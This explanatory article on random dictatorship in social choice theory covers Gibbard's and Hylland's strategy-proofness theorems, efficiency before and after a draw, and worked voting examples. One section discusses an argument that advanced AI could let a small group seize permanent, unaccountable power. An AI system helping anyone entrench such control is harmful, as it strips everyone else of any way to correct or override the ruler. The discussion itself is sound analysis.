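# Random dictatorship and the fairness of choosing a ruler by lot

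## What it means to choose a ruler by lot

In a random dictatorship, a group draws one of its members at random and adopts that person's favourite option. In the uniform version, all members have the same chance of being drawn. Some writers call the procedure random ballot or lottery voting. It is studied in social choice theory, which examines how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single choice. Economists care about it mostly because it is the only kind of rule based on people's rankings of three or more options that gives voters no reason to lie and never picks one option when everyone prefers another. Philosophers and lawyers have tended to care more about the equal chances in the uniform version.

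Some chance is hard to avoid in group decisions. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017), a survey of the field, starts with two people and two options, where one person wants a and the other wants b. Suppose that a rule with no chance in it picks a, and the two people then trade opinions. If the rule ignores who holds which opinion, it must still pick a, because each option still has one supporter. If it also ignores the options' names, it must now pick b, because a and b have swapped supporters. It cannot do both, so an impartial rule needs a coin toss for this case. Brandt points out that most ordinary elections also involve chance, since they usually break ties by lot. Random dictatorship uses chance even when there is no tie. If ninety-nine people want a and one wants b, they still draw lots, and the group gets b one time in a hundred.

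### What goes into the hat

A group that decides by lot can put the options themselves in a hat, one slip for each. An option with one supporter then has the same chance as an option with a thousand, and once the list is complete, nobody's preferences affect the result.

A ruler can also be chosen by drawing a ballot at random. In *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, Zeckhauser (1973) describes a system in which each voter writes down one name. One ballot is drawn from a revolving drum, and the candidate named on it wins. A candidate named by k of the m voters therefore wins with probability k/m. A candidate's chance rises in proportion to their votes, but a majority does not guarantee a win.

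The group can instead draw one of its members at random and give that person the power to decide. Zeckhauser thought this was equivalent to drawing a ballot, and for his purposes it is, because his voters face a fixed list of candidates, know what they want and answer one question. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, uses the word "ruler" for a voter whose ballot alone determines the result. A ruler in this technical sense has no army or term of office, and decides only that one vote.

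Two writers outside economics have defended drawing a ballot at random. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, would let a group use the draw to decide questions directly. He notes that the draw gives everyone an equal chance of deciding the outcome, but not of getting their way. If six people want A and four want B, each of the ten has a one in ten chance of casting the ballot that counts, but those who want A have a 60 percent chance of getting their way and those who want B have a 40 percent chance. Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, would use the draw only to elect a legislature, district by district. A party with 40 percent support in every district would win roughly 40 percent of the seats, because the luck evens out over many districts.

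Amar did not want to elect a governor this way, because one person cannot be a cross-section of the public. If two percent of voters favour eccentrics, a chamber of fifty will have about one eccentric, who can do little harm. In an election for governor, the same two percent gives an eccentric a one in fifty chance of winning, and an eccentric governor could paralyse the state. With a single powerful office, the luck can even out only over later elections, and the governor may have done the damage by then.

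One difference between drawing a ruler and drawing a ballot is that a ruler's options are open-ended. A ballot names something from a list everybody has seen, while a ruler can do whatever the office allows, including things nobody thought to list. A commenter under the blog post *Lottery Voting* makes a milder version of this point about elected representatives, who can write their own proposals and bargain over them, whereas a voter can only take or leave what is on offer. The others in a draw for ruler therefore have to guess what each possible winner would do, and may guess poorly.

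A ruler may also change after taking power, while a ballot stays as it was marked on the day of the vote. A ruler who learns and listens may be persuaded by the losers to accept a compromise that no ballot would have named. But a modest person whom the losers would have been content to see win may also give in to flattery or turn cruel.

How long the result lasts also matters. Amar rejected lotteries for votes on single bills because they would settle too little, since the losers could bring the same proposal back the next day and draw again. Lotteries for electing representatives avoid this problem because elections are held at fixed intervals, such as every two years. A draw for permanent power has the opposite defect, because the losers never get another draw.

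A lot also ignores the reasons for and against each option, which matters more when a group draws a person than when it draws a ballot. Stone argues in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) that lotteries are distinctively useful for their "sanitizing effect," which, according to a reviewer's note on the book, shields a decision from all reasons, good and bad. If a group draws from its whole membership, a vicious member has the same chance as anyone else. Drawing a ballot gives good reasons some influence, since few people will have voted for a candidate they know to be vicious. Amar saw that drawing ballots could easily become equivalent to drawing from the whole membership, because all the voters may simply write down their own names if the office is attractive enough. He suggested counting only ballots for candidates with more than, say, one percent of the vote.

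### Control that nobody can take back

For most of history no one could rule forever, because rulers die and depend on other people while they live. Writers on the long-term future now treat permanent rule as a more practical question because of artificial intelligence. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how advanced AI might leave a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. Large undertakings today need many people who are willing to do the work. If AI systems could do that work in the economy, government and the armed forces, whoever controlled the systems could manage without those people.

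Such control might also last. Strikes and uprisings work because a regime needs its subjects' labour or fears their force, and a fully automated state would have little need for their labour and little reason to fear them. AI systems could keep governing by a dictator's values after the dictator died, and a single power that ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals to bring it down. 80,000 Hours regards this as far from guaranteed, because AI systems may turn out less capable than many expect, or existing institutions may spread the gains and prevent the worst abuses.

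A lasting ruler is a person or small group whose choices fix the long-term future and whom nobody can later override. If there is going to be one, would it help if everyone had the same chance of being that ruler? To answer this, we need terms for describing chances, and we have to decide when to judge the arrangement.

### Before the draw and after it

In social choice theory, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to one. "A with 60 percent, B with 40 percent" is a lottery, and so is "A for certain".

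To compare lotteries, a person needs to know how much they value each outcome, not only how they rank the outcomes. The standard tool is expected utility, which is the sum of U(x)p(x) over all outcomes, where U(x) is the value the person puts on outcome x and p(x) is its probability. For example, a lottery with a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 40 percent chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 60.

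The values come from choices between gambles, following the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Each person's best outcome is set at 100 and the worst at 0. An outcome is worth 60 to someone who would be just as content to have it for certain as to take a 60 percent chance of the best outcome and a 40 percent chance of the worst. Someone who hates gambling will give middling outcomes high numbers, so the values already reflect dislike of risk. They do not allow comparisons between people. Ana's best outcome and Ben's are both 100 only because the scale was set that way, and anyone who wants to add their numbers together must first assume that a point for Ana matters as much as a point for Ben.

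Whether a lottery is efficient can depend on whether it is judged before or after the draw. Zeckhauser, who judges before the draw, gives the example of two risk-averse people who have $10,000 each and are forced to stake it all on one coin flip. Before the flip, both would rather keep their money. Afterward, one has $20,000 and the other has nothing, and no rearrangement could help the loser without making the winner worse off. The gamble is therefore inefficient when judged by prospects (ex ante) but efficient when judged by results (ex post).

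The assessment of the same coin flip is reversed when the question is fairness. Before the flip, the two people have identical prospects and nobody could complain of unequal treatment, but the result is unequal. Anyone who calls a draw fair or wasteful therefore has to say whether they are judging it before or after the result is known.

### Three people and a compromise

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara must choose one option. Each has a favourite that the other two consider worthless, and all three quite like a compromise, d.

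| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Ben | 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 |

Under uniform random dictatorship, a, b and c each have a one in three chance of being chosen. Option d has no chance, because nobody puts it first. Ana, Ben and Cara each have an expected utility of a third of 100, or about 33. If they had agreed on d, each would have had 60.

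Zeckhauser gives an early example of this kind, in which two voters each value their own favourite at 1, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 0.90. The draw is worth only 0.50 to each of them, which he considers a serious objection to it. In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) imagine ten people, of whom six favour one option and four another, but all like a third almost as much as their favourite. All ten would prefer the third for certain to a 60–40 draw between the other two. Each of these examples depends on how much people like the compromise. If Ana, Ben and Cara valued d at 10 instead of 60, their rankings would be the same, but all three would prefer the draw. At 33⅓, they would be indifferent between d and the draw.

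The table also works for a draw between people who will hold power, provided that a means "whatever Ana would do if she ruled", and likewise for b and c. This reading assumes that the others can foresee what Ana would do, and that she would not be persuaded to choose d once in charge. These simplifications do no harm as long as the question is about the draw itself.

Each person has the same one-third chance of winning the draw and of getting the option they want. (These two chances can differ if some options have more supporters than others. If Ben also wanted a, he and Ana would each have a two-thirds chance of getting it, while Cara would have a one-third chance of getting c.) But the draw always leaves one person at 100 and the other two at 0. Someone who thinks fairness depends on how a procedure treats people will be satisfied by the equal chances, while someone who thinks it depends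 on what people end up with will object that the unequal outcome matters too.

A procedure can treat everyone alike and still serve them all badly. Before the draw, d is better than the lottery for Ana, Ben and Cara, which can be shown without comparing one person's numbers with another's. After the draw, the winner is 40 better off than under d and the other two are each 60 worse off, so weighing the gain against the losses does require such a comparison. Either way, equal chances alone do not require this lottery, because choosing d for certain treats the three just as equally. However, a rule that could find d would have to use information about how much people like it, which a ballot with one name on it does not collect. Whether a better rule exists depends on whether Ana, Ben and Cara would still answer honestly once their answers about d could change the result.

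## Why only random dictatorship gives nobody a reason to lie

Economists would call it manipulation if Ana, Ben or Cara got a better result by giving a false answer about d. Ordinary voting rules give voters many opportunities to do this.

### Lying under ordinary voting rules

Under plurality voting, each person names one option, and the option with the most votes wins. In Brandt's example, five voters rank three options as follows.

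| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | a | b | c |
| Two | b | c | a |
| One | c | a | b |

If all five vote honestly, a and b get two votes each and c gets one. Suppose the group has agreed that ties go to b. Then b wins, which is the worst result for the voter who likes c best. If that voter names a instead, a wins by three votes to two, so the voter gets a better result by lying.

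Another voting rule might remove this opportunity to gain by lying, but it would create others. In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured that no reasonable voting system could prevent such lies, and Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved it for rules that do not use chance. If such a rule picks one winner from people's rankings and more than two options can win, then either one fixed person always gets their favourite among those options or, for some set of ballots, somebody gains by lying.

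Mark Satterthwaite found the same result independently in his doctoral thesis. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, he could not publish it in its original form because a journal had already accepted Gibbard's paper. *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions* (Satterthwaite, 1975) instead connected it to Kenneth Arrow's earlier theorem about combining individual rankings into a group ranking. Economists now call the result the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

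The theorem does not imply that people often lie. A rule counts as manipulable if even one set of ballots gives one voter a reason to lie, and that voter still has to guess how the others will vote. This difficulty creates its own unfairness, because only some voters have the resources to work out a lie that would help them, as Lederer (2025) points out in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*.

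### Rules that use chance

In his 1973 paper Gibbard had argued that nobody can say whether a voting rule is manipulable without knowing how it breaks ties. If it breaks them by lot, its results are really lotteries. His 1977 paper therefore deals with social decision schemes, which are rules that turn everyone's rankings into a lottery over the options. Voters rank all the options without ties. (If they may rank options as equal, further honest rules appear, such as one in which a fixed second person breaks the dictator's ties.)

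A voter deciding whether to lie is choosing between two lotteries, and their ranking of the candidates does not always determine which lottery they prefer. Gibbard therefore set a strict standard, under which a scheme is strategy-proof only if no voter can ever raise their expected utility by misreporting their preferences, however the others vote and whatever utilities fit the voter's true ranking. Equivalently, an honest ballot must give the voter at least as high a chance as any false ballot of getting their favourite, of getting one of their top two, and so on down the ranking.

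Random dictatorship meets this standard. Ana's ballot matters only if she wins the draw, and then she gets whatever she put first. If she puts anything but her favourite first, she loses her favourite when she wins the draw and changes nothing when she doesn't. Random dictatorship is also ex post efficient, meaning that it never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other option, because the winner is always somebody's favourite.

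Other schemes are strategy-proof too. In one of Gibbard's examples, the group collects ranked ballots, draws two options from a hat and uses the ballots to hold a majority vote between them. A lie can change the result only by making the option that the liar likes less win. Zeckhauser had suggested in 1973 that only variants of drawing a ballot would get people to reveal their rankings honestly. Gibbard noted that the pair vote is a counterexample on one reading of that claim.

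The pair vote can even choose option d, the compromise between Ana, Ben and Cara. The ballots need strict rankings, so suppose each person slightly prefers one of the two options they consider almost worthless. Ana ranks the options a, d, b, c, Ben ranks them b, d, c, a, and Cara ranks them c, d, a, b. Option d is in three of the six possible pairs and wins each time by two votes to one, so it has a 50 percent chance of winning overall. Options a, b and c each have a one in six chance. With the values from the earlier table, the pair vote is worth about 47 to each person, compared with about 33 under random dictatorship.

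If Ana, Ben and Cara all put d first, half of the time the pair vote still picks something they all like less, because half of the pairs do not include d. The pair vote is therefore not ex post efficient. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof scheme other than random dictatorship has this defect when there are three or more options.

### Swapping two neighbours on a ballot

The proof starts with the smallest possible lie, swapping two adjacent options in a ranking. Suppose a voter who ranks four options w, x, y, z considers swapping x and y. If the scheme is strategy-proof, the swap cannot change the chance of w. If the swap raised that chance, a voter with this ranking who cares only about getting w would lie. If it lowered that chance, a voter whose true ranking is w, y, x, z and who cares only about w would gain from the opposite lie. The same reasoning works for z, with voters who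 dread z and value the other three options almost equally. The swap can therefore only move probability between x and y. Gibbard calls a scheme with this property localized.

A swap that lifts y above x must also never lower y's chance of being chosen. If it did, x would gain the probability y lost, and a voter who prefers x would have a reason to lie and rank y above x. Gibbard calls a scheme that meets this condition nonperverse.

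Together, the two properties make a scheme strategy-proof. A liar can turn the true ranking into any false one by swapping neighbouring options one pair at a time, each time moving an option above one the liar really prefers. Each swap either leaves the probabilities unchanged or moves probability from the better option to the worse one, so the liar never gains by lying.

The Borda count, a well-known voting rule, shows how a voter can gain by lying when a rule lacks these properties. With three options, each ballot gives two points to the first choice, one to the second and none to the third, and the option with the most points wins. In another of Brandt's examples, three voters rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Option b wins with seven points, a has six and c has two. If one of the three voters who like a best dishonestly moves b to the bottom, b drops to six points and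 ties with a. Swapping b and c on that ballot helps a, so the Borda count is not localized.

Now suppose the group uses the points as lottery tickets. Each option's chance is its share of the fifteen points, so a has 6/15, b has 7/15 and c has 2/15. The same lie moves 1/15 from b to c and leaves a's chance at 6/15. The voter prefers b to c, so the lie only hurts them. This Borda lottery is strategy-proof.

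### One person or two options

Gibbard's main theorem describes every strategy-proof scheme in terms of two simple types. A scheme is unilateral if only one person's ballot can affect the result. Choosing Ana's favourite is unilateral, and so is tossing a coin between her top two options. A scheme is duple if only two options can win, however people vote. A majority vote between x and y is duple.

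According to the theorem, every strategy-proof scheme is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. The group could get exactly the same lottery by first drawing one scheme from a fixed list, with fixed probabilities, and then applying it to the ballots. In symbols,

d = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₘdₘ,

where d is the whole scheme, the weights α are positive and add up to one, and each of the schemes d₁ to dₘ is unilateral or duple and is itself strategy-proof. The pair vote is a mixture of duple schemes, one for each pair of options. Random dictatorship is a mixture of unilateral schemes, one for each person who could win the draw.

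To see why strategy-proof schemes split up in this way, suppose Ana swaps x and y, which are neighbours on her ballot. The probability that moves to y can depend only on Ana's own ballot and how the other voters rank x against y. If Ben, another voter, swaps two options other than y, he does not change y's chance, either before or after Ana's swap, so y's gain from her swap stays the same. If Ben swaps y with some option other than x, he does not change x's chance. Since y gains exactly what x loses, y's gain again stays the same.

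Gibbard then shows that these two influences simply add up:

probability moved to y = γ(how people rank x against y) + δ(Ana's ballot).

The first term behaves like a vote between x and y and produces the duple schemes. The second depends on Ana alone and produces a unilateral scheme for her. Gibbard works out each person's unilateral part, subtracts these parts from the original scheme, and shows that the remainder splits into separate contests between pairs of options.

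### Only favourites are left

Suppose there are at least three options and the scheme is strategy-proof and ex post efficient. Random dictatorship then follows from the mixture in two short steps, which Gibbard credits to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein.

If the mixture contained a duple scheme between x and y with a weight of 10 percent, then x or y would win at least 10 percent of the time, however people voted. But if everyone ranked a third option, z, above both x and y, an ex post efficient scheme would have to give x and y no chance of winning. The mixture therefore cannot contain any duple schemes.

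That leaves the unilateral schemes. Suppose one of them uses only Ana's ballot and sometimes picks y, even though Ana ranks x above y. If everyone else submits the same ballot as Ana, the scheme still sometimes picks y, because it ignores their ballots. But everyone now ranks x above y, so this violates ex post efficiency again. A scheme that uses only Ana's ballot must therefore always pick her favourite.

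The mixture now consists of one fixed weight for each person. If αᵢ is person i's weight, the chance of an option x is

p(x) = the sum of αᵢ over everyone whose favourite is x.

This is random dictatorship, though the weights may still be unequal. A fixed dictator is the special case where one person has all the weight. A scheme that treats everyone alike must give the same lottery when Ana and Ben swap ballots. If Ana's weight were 50 percent and Ben's were 30 percent, the swap would change the lottery whenever their favourites differed. Equal treatment therefore requires equal weights, so each of n people has a 1/n chance of being chosen.

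The argument still works if full ex post efficiency is replaced by a weaker condition called unanimity, which requires an option to win for certain if everyone puts it first. This is enough because both steps use only ballots on which everyone has the same favourite. In Lederer's statement of the result, uniform random dictatorship is the only strategy-proof scheme that treats all voters equally and satisfies unanimity.

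Gibbard thought this was bad news. He listed drawing a ballot among his "unattractive examples" and considered any mixture of unilateral and duple schemes a "grossly defective" way for a community to decide. Brandt considers the result much more positive than the theorem of 1973, because the uniform draw is fair in a way that a fixed dictator is not. The two assessments are compatible, because Gibbard was comparing the draw with the better voting rules people might have hoped for, while Brandt was comparing it with the only rules without chance that give nobody a reason to lie.

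### What happens without each condition

The theorem needs at least three options because the argument against duple schemes depends on a third option that everyone prefers. With only two options, majority rule is ex post efficient and uses chance only to break ties. It is also strategy-proof, since nobody can gain by voting for the option they like less. Majority rule also satisfies more people on average. In Brandt's example, two people want a and one wants b. Under majority rule, the average chance of getting one's way is 2/3. Under the uniform draw, it is only 5/9, because two people have a 2/3 chance and the third has a 1/3 chance. Brandt adds that the draw gives the minority some chance of getting its way.

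The theorem also assumes that voters may hold any ranking. Brandt (2023) reports in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* that if there is always an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and the number of voters is odd, then choosing that option is also strategy-proof. Dasgupta and Maskin list several conditions for a voting rule, including equal treatment of voters and options and resistance to lies by groups as well as individuals. They show that wherever the possible rankings are limited enough for some rule to meet all these conditions, majority rule is the only one that does.

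The Borda lottery shows why the theorem needs efficiency. Suppose everyone ranks x first, y second and z third. Each ballot gives two points to x, one to y and none to z, so the lottery picks x with probability two-thirds and y with probability one-third, even though everyone prefers x. The lottery is strategy-proof because it is equivalent to drawing one voter and one pair of options at random, then choosing whichever of the two that voter ranks higher. This is a mixture of unilateral schemes if the voter is drawn first, or of duple schemes if the pair is drawn first.

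Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, restate a theorem by Salvador Barberà from 1979 that covers all the rules of this kind. Any strategy-proof scheme that treats all voters alike and all options alike is a mixture of two sorts of lottery:

- In a point lottery, each voter hands out a total probability of 1/n according to a fixed scale, with no less for a higher place than for a lower one. Uniform random dictatorship gives all of it to the first choice.
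- In a support lottery, the group draws a pair of options, and each option's chance of winning depends only on how many voters prefer it to the other. More support never lowers the chance. The pair vote is an example, with the whole chance going to the majority's choice.

The Borda lottery belongs to both sorts. Among all these lotteries, only uniform random dictatorship never gives a chance to an option that everyone likes less than some other option. Allowing such options a small chance would not widen the choice of lotteries much, since Brandt and colleagues prove that the smaller the allowed chance, the closer the lottery must be to a random dictatorship.

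### Saving the draw for real disagreements

Random dictatorship draws lots even when almost everyone agrees. A group might prefer to use the draw only when opinion is badly split. For example, it could choose any option that a majority puts first, and draw a ballot only if there is no such option.

But the five voters from the first example show how this rule rewards lying. If they vote honestly, no option has a majority, so a and b each have a 40 percent chance and c has a 20 percent chance. Suppose the voter who ranks the options c, a, b values them at 100, 90 and 0. The honest lottery is then worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 56. If the voter names a instead, a has three votes out of five and wins for certain, which is worth 90. The false vote raises a's chance by 60 percentage points, and 40 of those come from b, the voter's last choice. Under random dictatorship, the same false vote would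 move only 20 percentage points, all of them from c to a.

Barberà (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that any rule that respects unanimity and does not leave too much to chance is either dictatorial or open to manipulation ("uniformly manipulable"). Lederer draws a harsher conclusion from later work by Jean-Pierre Benoît, that any strategy-proof scheme can, for some ballots, choose an option that all but one member of the group rank last. A rule that gives voters equal chances and no reason to lie cannot use the lottery only when the vote is close.

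A group could also try to put off the decision by agreeing on a shortlist. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, study rules that choose a shortlist, possibly by lot, and leave the final choice to a later stage. Voters rank the possible shortlists by what they expect to result from each. If voters may hold any beliefs about which shortlisted option will win, the only strategy-proof rules that respect unanimity draw one person by lot and shortlist only that person's favourite, which leaves nothing to decide later.

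More rules give nobody a reason to lie if voters assume that every option on the shortlist is equally likely to win. For example, the group can draw two people and shortlist the favourite of each. But if it later tosses a fair coin to pick between the two favourites, the result is the same as if it had drawn one of the two people in the first place, so the whole procedure is still random dictatorship, split into two stages. With exactly three options and at least four voters, Karmokar and colleagues find that some other shortlisting rules also work.

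### Ballots with numbers on them

All of these results concern ballots that contain only rankings. Ana can rank d second, but she cannot report that she values it at 60 rather than 10. Perhaps a rule that used such numbers could choose d when people value it highly and draw lots when they do not.

Suppose each voter reports a utility for every option, with the best at one, the worst at zero and the others anywhere in between. The economist Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that if there are at least three options and the rule respects unanimity, the only strategy-proof rules are still random dictatorships. The group can therefore use the numbers only to find out each voter's favourite.

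Hylland never published his paper, but Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) give a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. They explain that the problem is harder when voters give numbers instead of rankings, because Gibbard's method of swapping neighbours no longer works. Swapping two neighbouring options in a ranking can change only the chances of those two, whereas changing the number for one option might change the chances of all the options.

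Their proof begins with two people, Ana and Ben. Ana's favourite is a and Ben's is b, but Ben likes a almost as much as b. Ben could get a for certain by claiming it as his favourite, because he and Ana would then agree. To keep him honest, the rule has to offer him something almost as good as b, so nearly all of the probability must go to a and b. Dutta and colleagues then show that in cases like this the split between Ana's favourite and Ben's is always the same, for example 40 percent to 60 percent, whichever options are involved.

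Now suppose that Ana and Ben both report the compromise d as a very close second, and that the rule therefore gives d a 10 percent chance, with 35 percent for a and 55 percent for b. Suppose also that Ben's ballot stays the same but Ana's true favourite is d, she likes a almost as much and she considers b worthless. If she is honest, she has a 40 percent chance of getting d and a 60 percent chance of getting b. If she pretends that a is her favourite and d is a close second, her chance of getting a or d is 45 percent, so she will lie.

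To remove the temptation, the rule must give b at least 60 percent when Ana and Ben both report d as a close second. The same argument with Ben in Ana's place requires at least 40 percent for a, which leaves nothing for d. Nor can d get any chance when they like it less, because a strategy-proof rule never lowers an option's chance when a voter raises the number they report for it. Dutta and colleagues extend the result to larger groups by first treating two of the voters as one.

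An example of the drawback is a group of a thousand people who each have a different favourite but all have the same second choice. By Hylland's theorem, the second choice would have no chance of being chosen even if everyone reported valuing it at 0.99.

The theorem depends on letting people report values as close together as they like. Dutta and colleagues also give an example with two people and three options in which ballots only allow values in fixed steps. If both people value a compromise at one half or more, a strategy-proof rule can give it a chance of up to η/(1 + η), where η is the size of the step. That limit is 20 percent with steps of a quarter and about 1.5 percent with steps of 1/64. As the steps shrink, strategy-proof rules must get closer to random dictatorship. Dutta and colleagues suspect that few rules allow such compromises when there are four or more options.

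Changing the weights in the draw does not solve the problem either. A lottery is ex ante efficient if no other lottery gives someone more expected utility and nobody less. Gibbard proved that with three or more options, a strategy-proof scheme based on rankings can guarantee ex ante efficient lotteries only if it makes one fixed person the dictator.

Suppose Ana has a 40 percent chance of winning the draw and the others share the remaining 60 percent. Ana's favourite is x and all the others want z. Each side values its own favourite at 100 and the other's at 0, so the draw is worth 40 to Ana and 60 to each of the others. If Ana values a third option, y, at 50 and the others value it at 70, everyone would prefer getting y for certain to holding the draw. Gibbard proves that a compromise like this can be constructed for any set of weights that gives more than one person a chance. A group that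 wants honest rankings and a chance for more than one person must therefore accept that everyone will sometimes expect to do worse from the draw than from an available compromise.

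## What random dictatorship gives up

The uniform draw is worth about 33 to each of Ana, Ben and Cara. The compromise d would give each of them 60 for certain, but the draw never picks it.

### A compromise that nobody puts first

This loss is compatible with the theorem, because ex post efficiency applies to options one at a time. Ana likes a best, so no option is better than a for everyone, and the same goes for b and c. Nothing is better than d for everyone either, so a rule may pick d but does not have to. However, all three prefer d to the lottery over a, b and c.

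Rankings alone cannot show the loss. A lottery is ordinally efficient if no other lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, whatever utilities fit their rankings. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) points out that when everyone has a single favourite, any lottery over those favourites is ordinally efficient. For example, a lottery that was better in this sense than a one in three chance each of a, b and c would have to give a at least one third, since otherwise it would be worse for Ana if she cared only about a. By the same reasoning, it would have to give b and c at least one third each. These chances add up to one, so it would be the same lottery. To tell that the draw is wasteful, one has to know that the three value d at 60 and not at 10.

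The calculation extends to larger groups. If n people each have a different favourite that the others consider worthless, the draw is worth 100/n to each. A compromise worth c to everyone is better than the draw whenever c is more than 100/n. This threshold is 33⅓ for three people, 10 for ten and 0.1 for a thousand. If some people share a favourite, the largest faction is the hardest to satisfy. A faction with 60 percent of the members has a 60 percent chance of getting its way, so it gains from the compromise only if c is above 60.

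People may also value each other's favourites. If the others' favourites are worth v to a person on average, the draw is worth 100/n + v(n − 1)/n to them. In a very large group the first term is close to zero, so the compromise is better for that person if it is worth more than about v.

### When people have tied favourites

Gibbard's theorem covers only strict rankings. If the person who wins the draw has two equal favourites, the procedure needs a way to break the tie. Random serial dictatorship breaks ties by putting the whole group in a random order. The first person keeps only their favourites, the second keeps whichever of those they like best, and so on. If several options remain at the end, the group picks one by lot. When everyone has a single favourite, the first person's favourite wins, just as in ordinary random dictatorship.

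Random serial dictatorship is strategy-proof and ex post efficient, but unlike random dictatorship, it does not always meet the stricter requirement of ordinal efficiency. An example by Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong has four people, here called Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan, and four new options.

| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Ana | w and y tied, then x, then z |
| Ben | x and z tied, then w, then y |
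| Cara | w, z, x, y |
| Dan | x, y, w, z |

If Cara comes first, w wins, and if Dan comes first, x wins. If Ana comes first, w and y survive, and the next person chooses between them. Ben and Cara would choose w, and Dan would choose y. If Ben comes first, x and z survive. Ana and Dan would choose x, and Cara would choose z. Altogether, w and x have a 5/12 chance each, and y and z have a 1/12 chance each.

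If the chances of y and z are moved to w and x, so that w and x have one half each, all four people are better off, whatever their utilities are. Ana is just as likely as before to get one of her favourites and no longer risks z, her last choice. The same is true of Ben, whose last choice is y. Cara and Dan each have a better chance of their favourite and no longer risk their last choice. The original lottery is therefore wasteful, even though each order of choosing leads to a result that cannot be improved for everyone. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) shows that ex post efficiency guarantees efficiency before the draw exactly when a half-and-half mixture of two efficient lotteries is always efficient too.

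Brandl and colleagues prove that no way of breaking ties can avoid the waste and remain even weakly strategy-proof, if there are at least four people and four options and the rule treats all people and all options alike. Weak strategy-proofness is a much looser requirement than Gibbard's, because it counts a lie as a gain only if the lie helps the voter whatever utilities fit their true ranking. The proof assumes that a weakly strategy-proof and ordinally efficient rule agrees with random dictatorship whenever everyone has a single favourite, then derives a contradiction by applying the rule to thirteen sets of ballots.

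In one of these sets, Ana ranks w and y joint first and x and z joint last, and Ben does the opposite. Cara ranks w first, z second and the others joint last. Dan ranks x and y joint first, then w, then z. Earlier steps show that the rule must give w and x one half each. Suppose Ben changes his ballot to rank x first, then w and y tied, then z. Everyone now prefers w to z, so the rule must give z no chance. The chance of x must stay at one half. If it rose, Ben would gain by submitting the new ballot when his true preferences were the old ones. If it fell, he would gain by submitting the old ballot when his true preferences were the new ones.

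Two similar changes to Ana's ballot leave her with y first, w and x tied, and z last. Ana and Ben are now mirror images, so x and y must have equal chances, and the steps so far make each chance one half. Now suppose Dan comes to like x slightly more than y. Everyone then has a single favourite, so the rule has to follow random dictatorship, which gives x one half and w and y one quarter each. If Dan instead claims that x and y are still tied, he gets x or y with one half chance each. He prefers y to w, so this is better for him whatever his utilities are.

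The result holds even for rules that do not agree with random dictatorship on strict rankings. A computer first proved this stronger theorem by working through 47 sets of ballots. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) later proved it in less than two pages.

When a group shares out objects such as dormitory rooms or school places, ties between outcomes are common because people usually care only about what they get themselves. Under random serial dictatorship, people pick in a random order. Brandt, Greger and Romen (2023) explain in *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship* that a rival method, the probabilistic serial rule, is ordinally efficient but gives people reasons to lie about their preferences.

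Random serial dictatorship is the only ex post efficient and strategy-proof way to assign objects that treats people with the same ranking alike if there are at most three people, or exactly four people and four objects. *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (Ben Zaquen and Holzman, 2026) shows that other rules also qualify in all other cases, so random serial dictatorship lacks the general uniqueness of random dictatorship. These other rules do not eliminate the waste, because Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin had already shown that no strategy-proof rule that treats equals alike is always ordinally efficient.

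### How much chance an honest rule can give a compromise

In the pair vote example, the strict rankings are a, d, b, c for Ana; b, d, c, a for Ben; and c, d, a, b for Cara. Option d beats each of the others by two votes to one. Economists call an option that wins all its head-to-head votes a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied voting in the eighteenth century.

A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner cannot be strategy-proof. Suppose there are only three options, and Ana ranks them a, c, b, Ben ranks them b, c, a, and Cara ranks them c, a, b. Option c is the Condorcet winner. If Ana swaps c and b on her ballot, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so there is no Condorcet winner and the rule must choose some other way. If a now has any chance of winning, Ana gains from the swap when she only slightly prefers c to b. If only b or c has a chance, Ben or Cara can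 gain from the same kind of swap on a similar set of ballots.

With m options and at least three voters, the largest chance a strategy-proof scheme can guarantee the Condorcet winner is 2/m, according to the same work by Brandt and colleagues that restates Barberà's theorem. The pair vote reaches this limit because the Condorcet winner is in m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs and wins every time. Its chance is 50 percent with four options and 10 percent with twenty. Point lotteries do worse because they depend only on where each option stands on the ballots. For some sets of ballots, about half of the options could each become the Condorcet winner if voters rearranged the other options around it. A point lottery would have to give all of them the guaranteed chance already, and those chances cannot add up to more than one.

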